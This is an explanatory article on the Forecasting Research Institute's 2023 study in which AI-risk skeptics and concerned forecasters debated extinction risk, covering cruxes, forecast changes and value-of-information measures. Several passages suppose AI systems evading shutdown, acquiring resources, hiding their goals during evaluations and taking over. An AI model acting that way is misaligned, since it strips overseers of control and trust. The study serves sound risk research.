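# The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk

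## Why the project was run and how it worked

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an eight-week study to find out why people disagreed about the risk of AI destroying humanity by 2100. It had 11 people who thought this very unlikely work with 11 who thought the danger serious. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but the two were still far apart, with a median forecast of 0.12% in the skeptical group and 20% in the concerned group.

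### The 2022 tournament and its critics

FRI studies forecasting, with a particular interest in distant and unlikely events. Philip Tetlock, one of the study's authors, is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose earlier forecasting tournaments gave rise to the term "superforecaster", which means a generalist with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions about world events. Nobody has a track record on forecasts for the year 2100. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days.

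From June to October 2022, FRI brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast near-term questions accurately tend to share a particular view of the long term. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, in which participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

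It is difficult to reward accuracy in forecasts about 2100 or human extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, described FRI's workaround in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). FRI used an ordinary scoring rule for questions that would resolve by 2030. For the rest, it scored each forecast by how close it was to the median of other participants, excluding those the forecaster had interacted with. McCluskey thought this created an incentive for groupthink, though perhaps one too weak to do much harm.

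The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every source of extinction that FRI asked about. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI, with the median AI expert putting extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For an AI catastrophe, defined in the tournament as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

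Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's results, that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives to share good arguments. McCluskey noticed that the superforecasters had, if anything, grown more skeptical about AI risk during the discussion. The continued disagreement was odder because the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. FRI reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

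Some readers and participants had a simple explanation, that the tournament had been a poor debate. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in July 2023 that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he wondered whether even the AI experts might be "people who make robot arms or something", and doubted that anyone could absorb the subject in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

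McCluskey similarly complained that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. His impression is limited evidence, because he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. FRI describes the expert sample as including well-published AI researchers from leading industrial and academic laboratories, alongside graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology and generalist researchers from think tanks. Still, there were few AI experts. By McCluskey's count, 27 experts in the field answered the question on AI extinction, compared with 88 superforecasters, and he suspected that this put some mild peer pressure on the experts.

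McCluskey also thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly across 59 questions, and that it had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as when an AI whose goals differ from ours would become dangerous, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The tournament had almost no questions of that kind that events this decade could settle. The best he could find was the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment in 2030, which skeptics put at $100 million and worried participants at $156 million, and he did not expect the answer to change anyone's view of extinction risk by much.

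He took some of the blame himself. After so long on LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss AI risk, he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people regarded recent AI progress as hype, and he was not ready to argue with them. So the superforecasters might not have absorbed the case for worry, but the people who were worried might also have spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

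Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comment threads could handle a subject this complex, and had wanted to set up calls where people could examine each other's assumptions. In a March 2023 post-mortem, which Rosenberg and colleagues also quote, Laird wrote that engagement fell during the tournament, with fewer comments and messages.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that they designed the follow-up partly to test these criticisms. Laird's post-mortem came out a few weeks before the new project started, but Alexander and McCluskey published theirs in July 2023, after it had ended, so FRI cannot have been responding to those two. FRI does seem to have seen the same weaknesses, since almost every feature of the new design relates to one of them: fewer people, more hours from each, a single subject, live conversation, and opponents whom the AI-safety community had picked.

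### Adversarial collaboration

The method comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for joint work by researchers with competing views. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, each side must show that it can state the other's position fairly. The two sides then agree in advance on the kinds of data that would move each toward the other's view. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

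Opponents in a laboratory science can end an adversarial collaboration by running an experiment they have agreed on. No experiment will settle whether AI destroys humanity by 2100, and waiting to find out is impractical. FRI instead looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would be expected to change someone's forecast for 2100. If the two sides could name such questions in advance, they would agree on what evidence mattered, and the next few years would supply the data. FRI's staff had written the tournament's questions themselves, but for this project they asked the participants to help find the cruxes.

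### The question in dispute

Everyone forecast the same thing: "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" Human extinction would count. So would what the study calls unrecoverable collapse, which could take either of two forms:

- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100; or
- the human population stays below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

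These thresholds are extreme. World output in 2019 was about $85 trillion (in 2015 dollars), so the economic form of collapse means losing about 99% of that and not recovering for several times as long as our species has existed. A disaster that killed 90% of people would not count if the world recovered over some centuries.

AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. The panel was to consist of researchers then on the staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that paid for the study. Half would come from its work on global health and well-being, and half from its work on long-run risks to humanity. Extinction would leave no panel to vote, so in practice the rule defined what forecasters were to imagine. It was broad enough to cover both a machine killing everyone on its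 own and a terrorist group doing so with a pathogen that it could not have made without recent AI.

Under another clause, the question would not resolve as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital entities, even though biological humanity would end.

The definition of catastrophe excludes two outcomes that many people fear. Humans could survive but lose control of the future to AI systems, or human well-being could suffer a lasting decline while population and output stay above the thresholds. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast during the project because they had come to think takeover somewhat more likely relative to catastrophe, so the lower forecast doesn't indicate that they were less worried about AI. In a separate survey with a thousand-year horizon, FRI asked about very low well-being and large losses of population.

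### Who took part

FRI recruited the skeptics from its earlier tournament. It chose 11 participants who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1%, who were known for collaborating well, and whose written reasoning had impressed the research team or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. "Skeptic" is a relative term, since many of the 11 described themselves as concerned about advanced AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

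FRI recruited the concerned group differently. It started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely for reputable AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew AI well, including people from the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. It looked for good communicators whom it expected to put AI existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. It did not test for this, and one of the 11 started at 4%. Several of the 11 had strong public forecasting records, so the study did not simply compare good forecasters with people who knew about AI.

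Open Philanthropy funded the project, recommended participants for the concerned group, suggested reading for the other group, and sent a speaker. Its involvement partly addresses the complaint that the tournament had lacked people who could make the case for AI risk, because a leading funder of AI safety research had now vouched for those making it. It also means that the concerned group represents one intellectual community more than AI researchers in general. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the medians describe two camps and don't show how opinion divides among experts or the public.

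Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants aliases to keep them anonymous. Skeptics have names starting with A to K (Blake, Flint, Gus), and members of the concerned group have names starting with P to Z (Riley, Stella, Zoe).

### The eight weeks

The main activities ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to ten hours a week. The skeptics put in far more time than the concerned group.

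FRI first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI that the funder's staff recommended. Most of them later attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar preparation for the concerned participants. The study therefore tested whether skeptics would change their views after hearing the case for concern better than it tested whether concerned participants would change theirs after hearing the case against it.

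Early on, participants gave forecasts, with written reasons, on the main question and on the prospect of explosive economic growth. Most of the debate then took place on an online forum, which was also the forecasting platform. Moderators identified the main points of disagreement, opened threads on them, and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative.

Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and left a few unmoderated. The two people had to summarize each other's views and then try to come up with cruxes together, while the moderator guided the conversation and asked follow-up questions. These calls were the part of the design closest to Kahneman's idea and to what Laird had found missing from the tournament.

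Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and also considered some from AI experts in a parallel FRI project called Conditional Trees. Every two weeks, the staff picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked all participants for a "flash" forecast, which took about ten minutes. The 33 flash questions covered subjects including a war over Taiwan, regulation in the United States, and a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari.

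Four questions got about an hour of each forecaster's time:

- whether AI would cause a pair of escalating disasters by 2030;
- whether the US government would adopt at least five of a list of 12 AI policies by the end of 2030;
- whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (its name was then ARC Evals), or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown;
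- whether world output would jump by more than 15% in a year by 2070.

The first three were more careful versions of flash questions. The last had a horizon 40 years longer than the others, so it could not serve as an early signal in the same way.

For each crux, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI could use those answers and the original forecast to calculate how much a person expected to learn from the crux. An event that would completely change someone's mind might still score poorly if that person thought it almost certain not to happen.

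At the end, a survey asked participants for the best arguments on each side, including the side they rejected. Rosenberg and colleagues used the survey, the discussions and the forecasts to examine four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed:

1. They had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things from AI in the short term, by 2030.
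3. They expected different things in the longer term, through 2100 or beyond, from AI or from society's response to it.
4. They differed in their basic view of the world, for instance in what kinds of evidence they trusted or how resilient they thought humanity was.

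## How far the forecasts moved, and why

The median skeptic put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 0.10% when the project began and 0.12% when it ended. The median member of the concerned group went from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, almost all the movement was on the concerned side, although both medians changed by about a fifth of their starting value.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "mild convergence", and it looks even milder when measured by group means. The concerned group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, but the skeptics also became slightly less worried by this measure, as their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

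### Who changed their forecast

In a group of 11 people, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. In the concerned group, the same participant gave that forecast at the start and at the end, moving from 25% to 20%. If that person had not changed their forecast, the group's median would have stayed at 25% despite everyone else's changes. The rise in the skeptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% is also one person's revision. The individual forecasts, which FRI published with participants' reasons, are therefore more informative than the group medians.

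Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, five kept them the same, and nobody went up. The six were:

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking over without wiping people out |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public and political attention to AI risk |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Our species' record of driving other human species extinct looked less bleak |
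| 21% | 18% | Regulation in the EU and US now seemed likely to reduce the risk |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

The participant who went from 60% to 30% accounts for 30 points of the six's combined drop of 55 percentage points. That participant thought the change in public attitudes had made people more likely to coordinate to slow or stop research on AI capabilities.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, one stayed at 0.5%, and one corrected a typo. The changes were tiny in percentage points, but some were large in proportion. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period when AI systems would be gaining control over humans but would not yet be clearly superior. The skeptic compared this to a "Thucydides Trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens an established one.

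Another skeptic raised their forecast a hundredfold, from one in a hundred million to one in a million. On a call, they had guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. But someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold in future. The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold for that reason, and later raised it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

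The skeptics who went down had equally varied reasons. One worked through a series of questions from Carlsmith, got a figure about a hundredth of their original forecast, and halved the forecast to 0.1%. Another started at 3% and ended at 2%. They first went up after discussing instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. They then came down after considering how many events extinction would require and the prospect that regulation would hold back open-source AI. A third cut their forecast without explanation, then doubled it to 0.02% because most other people's forecasts were higher.

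### The debate and the news

OpenAI had just released GPT-4 when the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited that response. One of the three was the group's median forecaster, so the median's drop from 25% to 20% came, by that participant's own account, from the response to GPT-4 and not from the skeptics' arguments.

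The two influences are hard to separate, though. The participant who went from 21% to 18% credited "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which the project may well have prompted, since it kept asking people to forecast AI policy. The one who went from 65% to 55% credited the forum discussions and the flash forecasts. Some skeptics were also following the news, and one raised their forecast partly because Geoffrey Hinton and others who helped develop the technology saw risks in it.

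The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these effects. FRI could have recruited more people with the same views, randomly assigned some of them to forecast over the same eight weeks without meeting the other side, and compared the changes. Even the modest convergence might have happened without the debate, because FRI picked people whose views were far apart, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones the next time. The debate might also have had a larger effect than the totals suggest, if GPT-4's abilities would have made the concerned group more worried without the skeptics there to argue with them.

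The reasons people gave are useful, but they don't solve this problem, because people often have limited insight into why they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants often told FRI they would change their forecasts very little if governments adopted particular AI policies, but several of them then made substantial changes because policymakers had begun paying attention.

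### Whether the two sides understood each other

The hours participants spent are some of the main evidence against FRI's first hypothesis, that the two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group. The skeptics spent longer partly because of their extra preparation and partly because they chose to spend more time on their forecasts and written reasons.

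The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project over eight weeks. At the recommended pace, the 33 flash forecasts would take five and a half hours, the four longer questions about four hours, and the fortnightly calls another four. That leaves only roughly 17 hours for all the reading, writing and arguing on the forum.

The other main piece of evidence is the final survey, in which FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Many of the answers match well across the two groups. Claire, a skeptic, pointed to the "many steps" between the present and extinction, several of them improbable. Yael, from the concerned group, summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that several things would all have to happen. James, another skeptic, thought that extinction or anything close to it was really hard to bring about, and Pascal, from the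 concerned group, listed the same point among the skeptics' best.

Skeptics could also state the concerned group's arguments. Riley, who was concerned, argued that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is probably a hard technical problem, and that developers have strong incentives to press ahead whether or not anyone solves it. Kim, a skeptic, gave both points as good arguments for the other side, writing that even if humans could deploy advanced AI safely, "they won't (because they aren't)". Blake, another skeptic, wrote in the role of a concerned participant and complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

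However, each group's summary of the other's case had gaps. The skeptics left out the first item on the concerned group's own list, that human survival would require many things to go right. They were much more likely to credit the concerned group with a precautionary argument, that even an improbable disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. The concerned group mentioned only in passing two of the skeptics' main points: that there is little reason to expect AI systems to want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. The first of these points is important because Rosenberg and colleagues think a significant amount of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI systems' goals.

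Summarizing an argument is also a fairly weak test of understanding it. After eight weeks on a shared forum, people could repeat the other side's main points without understanding why anyone found them convincing. FRI's researchers sorted the answers into themes and judged for themselves how closely each side's summaries matched the other side's own arguments. A harder test would have removed the names and asked skeptics to pick out which summaries of their position came from real skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to achieve.

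The researchers asked participants what they thought of the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or worse. The researchers did not ask participants whether they felt understood, but some people on both sides complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

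One published exchange shows how people could follow an argument closely without being persuaded. Blake asked why an immortal AI that wanted humans dead would hurry. An FRI moderator, presenting the concerned side's case, replied that the universe is expanding, so more resources become unreachable every year, and that humans who had built one such system might build a rival. Blake answered that a system that intelligent could find plentiful energy without competing with people, and that earlier predictions of catastrophe, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, had sounded well reasoned but had not come true. The moderator eventually suggested that they really disagreed about how strongly an AI would be driven to acquire resources, and asked whether Blake would be more worried if a deployed system stole money to buy computing power.

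Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first hypothesis "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The study makes it hard to believe that these skeptics were unworried because nobody had explained the problem to them. It is much weaker evidence that each side understood the other well, or that other skeptics would respond the same way.

### What readers made of it

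Press coverage tended towards the stronger reading. In Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement did not come from differences in information or a lack of exposure to opposing views, because the collaboration would then have changed people's forecasts more. This is a reasonable inference about the 22 participants. The article also simplified the study by presenting it as a dispute between experts and superforecasters.

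The sharpest debate about what the lack of movement meant was in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the authors' March 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, thought the result was a bad sign for the concerned group. He argued that if careful people with no particular reason to be biased spend many hours on a long, informal argument and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. He also thought the incentives were unequal, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their forecast to 2% or 3%.

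Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, objected that FRI had selected these superforecasters because they disagreed, so failing to persuade them was very different from failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. He added that their track records came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several members of the concerned group had equal or better records.

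Mathers conceded the point about selection but said the tournament had used something closer to a random draw of superforecasters, and their forecasts had not moved either. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, agreed that the result was somewhat informative. The skeptics could have started low and risen a few points as they discovered holes in their thinking, but they didn't.

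FRI's cutoff was not very extreme, since at least half of the tournament's superforecasters would have met it, and this also supports Mathers's argument. But his argument combines two incomplete tests. The tournament had a broad group of superforecasters but a thin debate, while the follow-up had a thorough debate among people FRI had chosen for their skepticism. Neither shows how 80 hours of reading and argument would change the forecast of a typical superforecaster, let alone one who began at 3% or 5%.

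Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem in the Forum thread. He expected AI systems that seized power to keep some humans alive and the economy growing, so he thought FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he feared from an AI takeover. Josh Rosenberg, the report's lead author, replied that FRI had tried to write a broader definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for judging it, and that its advisers on the concerned side had thought the narrower one captured enough. He also pointed to a less extreme question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned group. This suggests that the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive, but it doesn't address takeovers in which AI kills hardly anyone.

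A commenter called ramekin suggested that personality might explain why the forecasts barely moved. People differ in how dangerous they find the world and how open they are to strange ideas, and those traits would hardly change in eight weeks. FRI did not measure personality. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and wondered whether the skeptics were more conscientious, but this is still speculation.

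FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, also discussed the project in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His case for FRI's forecasts of existential risk was more modest and did not depend on anyone being persuaded. He argued that even if both experts and accurate forecasters are wrong, publishing their probabilities gives other people a reference point, so they can say whether they are more or less worried and why.

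The peer-reviewed journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. At 17 pages, it is far shorter than the original report, and the authors changed the subtitle from "the potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits". The study still has no comparison group, a gap that peer review cannot fix.

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars who had completed such collaborations, across 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The collaborations usually led to a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. These figures may overstate the method's success, because the sample leaves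 out anyone whose project fell apart.

By a loose count, FRI's participants were more flexible than those scholars, since 15 of the 22 changed their forecasts for some reason other than a typo, but most of them didn't change very much.

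## Which events by 2030 would change minds

Most of the 22 participants had changed their views only slightly after debating each other, so FRI also asked which events would change their minds. FRI's second hypothesis was that skeptics and concerned participants disagreed because they had different short-term expectations. If that was right, a skeptic and a concerned participant who both knew what would happen over the next few years should give similar forecasts.

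The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10%. The medians were 25% and 1% for METR finding that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the disagreement would remain even if both groups knew the answers. If METR found these abilities, the median forecast of existential catastrophe would be 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. If it did not, the medians would be 22.8% and 0.1%.

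### Cruxes and red flags

FRI ranked its cruxes by their expected effect on someone's forecast, which takes into account how likely each event is. It called an event a "red flag" if it would greatly raise the forecast and a "green flag" if it would greatly lower it, however unlikely the event was. People often call these events cruxes too.

The question about escalating disasters was whether AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, cause a second disaster with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. If this happened, the median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave it only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

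These are some of the flags, with each group's median forecasts:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two escalating AI disasters | Skeptics | 0.25% | 1.3% (up from 0.1%) |
| METR finds the three abilities | Skeptics | 1% | 1% (up from 0.1%) |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Skeptics | 5% | 0.05% (down from 0.1%) |
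| Two major powers at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% (up from 25%) |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% (down from 25%) |
| A language model that will never describe violence, backed by sound theory | Concerned | 10% | 8% (down from 25%) |
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% (down from 25%) |

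Several concerned participants explained that they cared about the violence question for its theory, because nobody could produce such a proof about a language model without understanding these models far better than anyone did in 2023.

### How much one person expects to learn

FRI's formula starts from three probabilities for each person and crux. P(U) is the person's current forecast of existential catastrophe, P(C) is the chance they give the crux event, and P(U|C) is their forecast of catastrophe if that event happens. FRI calculated P(U|not C), the forecast if the event doesn't happen, from these three, since P(U) must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen.

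The value of information is then:

Value of information = P(C) × KL[P(U|C) from P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C) from P(U)]

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q on a yes-or-no question, it is p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). FRI used base-10 logarithms. If the new forecast is right, the result is how much replacing the old forecast with it improves a person's logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, on average.

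Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened, which implies that she would lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The divergence is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

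That number is hard to interpret alone, so FRI divided it by the highest value any question could have for someone with the same starting forecast. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe was going to happen would have that value, which is 0.2173 for someone who starts at 20%. The question about self-replication scored 2.08% of that, a modest share but about as high as the concerned group's better questions scored.

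A question has no value of information for someone whose forecast would be the same whatever the answer. *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's documentation for the study's data, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her forecast would still be 3% if this happened, so the question had zero value of information for her.

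Someone with a very low forecast cannot expect to learn much from any question. If a skeptic at 0.1% saw a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, that possibility would account for the whole 0.1%, and the forecast would have to be zero in every other case. A chance above 10% would contradict the skeptic's present forecast. On FRI's scale, a person at 0.1% can expect to learn at most about 0.0034, compared with 0.24 for a person at 25%.

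FRI chose a logarithmic measure partly because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more important than one from 15% to 18%. But its formula gives the second change a divergence almost nine times as large. The first change scores higher only when each divergence is divided by the maximum for its starting point, so percentages of the maximum are a better guide than raw values when comparing the two groups.

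### What each group wanted to know

Apart from the question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, this was whether the median probability of extinction from AI among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would rise from 0.38% to at least 5% when they were asked again in 2030. The question's informativeness was 1.15% of the maximum for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant.

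The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The question was worth 2.43% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic. Gus, a skeptic, wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". He wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds if they couldn't convince him now.

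The groups' other top questions also differed. The concerned group would learn most from whether major powers go to war, the METR question, and whether someone finds a theoretical solution to alignment. The skeptics' list included whether leading superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of killing everyone by 2100, whether AI would swing an election on its own initiative, and whether a developer would shut down an expensive system because it sought power. These questions fit the skeptics' doubts about whether AI could kill everyone and whether it would try to.

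For the skeptics, the METR question ranked second by median percentage of the maximum, at 0.90%, but eighth by median raw value. The ranks differ because the two medians can come from different people. When FRI combined the skeptics' conditional forecasts with the concerned group's probabilities for the events, the METR question rose to second by raw value, and its median raw value was more than a hundred times higher. If the concerned group is right about how likely METR is to find these abilities, the question is much more informative for the skeptics than their own forecasts imply.

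Six questions had no value to the median person in either group:

- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030;
- whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment;
- whether AI would write at least five published review articles and five top-ten phone apps on its own;
- whether Democrats and Republicans would differ at least twofold in how often they called AI a top priority;
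- whether at least four peer-reviewed studies would show AI models pursuing instrumental goals such as acquiring resources;
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other outside experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals.

Some of these results reflect the wording of the questions more than their subject. Both groups thought instrumental goals were important, but two concerned participants, Ume and Wesley, thought respectively that a demonstration would be easy to produce and that everything depended on who was judging. Many participants saw little connection between economic growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s.

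A median of zero also hides some disagreement. Four of the eight concerned participants who answered the growth question would have become more worried after growth that fast. The median was still zero, apparently because FRI used the lower of the two middle values when an even number of people answered.

Questions scored higher when they were chosen for each person individually. The median concerned participant's best question scored 5.3% of the maximum, and the median skeptic's scored 9.5%. These figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best result from more than 30 forecasts, most of them made in ten minutes, also picks out careless answers that happen to look informative.

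### Whether an answer would bring people together

A question can teach both sides something without bringing them closer. FRI therefore calculated a second measure, the value of discrimination, for each of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant:

Value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C happens + P(not C) × disagreement if C does not happen]

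Disagreement here is the KL divergence between the two people's forecasts, summed over both directions. FRI called a question a convergent crux if the pair would expect to disagree less once they knew the answer (a positive result), and a divergent crux if they would expect to disagree more (a negative result).

The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so FRI combined their estimates. It converted each probability into odds, multiplied the odds together, took the square root and converted the result back into a probability.

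In an ideal case, one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which one puts at 1% and the other at 44%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether the growth happens would remove 99.3% of the pair's disagreement. The real groups did not resemble this pair, although FRI's second hypothesis implied that they would.

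The METR question was the best convergent crux FRI found. For 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions, it reduced expected disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030. The runner-up, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, ranked first for only seven.

FRI illustrated the METR result with the median pair on this question, a skeptic called Blake and a member of the concerned group called Yael. Blake put the chance that METR would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining these gives 22.2%.

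| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Weighting the last two rows by 22.2% and 77.8% gives an expected disagreement of about 0.466, and Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction in disagreement at 5.35%. They write that the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but they seem to have calculated this by reducing the original gap by 5.35%. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point.

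Even the 5% reduction in the expected gap depends on how FRI combined the two estimates of P(C). Yael's possible future forecasts, weighted by her own P(C) of 31.5%, must average out to her present forecast, and Blake's forecast hardly moves. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points using her probability. Using Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9, because he thinks METR will probably find nothing and Yael will become less worried. Someone who averaged their two probabilities would expect the 5% reduction, but Yael herself expects none.

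If METR has not found these abilities in AI by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 22.8%, since AI would have advanced for years without developing them. The skeptics would become much more worried if METR did find them, but they think this is so unlikely that it adds little to the expected convergence between the groups.

A positive finding would make eight of the 11 concerned participants and nine of the 11 skeptics more worried. The other two skeptics would not change their forecasts. Kim, a skeptic whose forecast would rise from 0.02% to 5%, feared an AI that spread like a virus and worked in secret towards a hidden goal. James, another skeptic, gave the finding less weight because models might only barely pass, and a pass would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

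The other three concerned participants would be less worried. Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume doubted that anyone would test a dangerous system so openly, or that a capable system with bad intentions would reveal itself when it had little chance of taking over. Ume thought a positive result would most likely come from a system that was already aligned and cooperating with the test.

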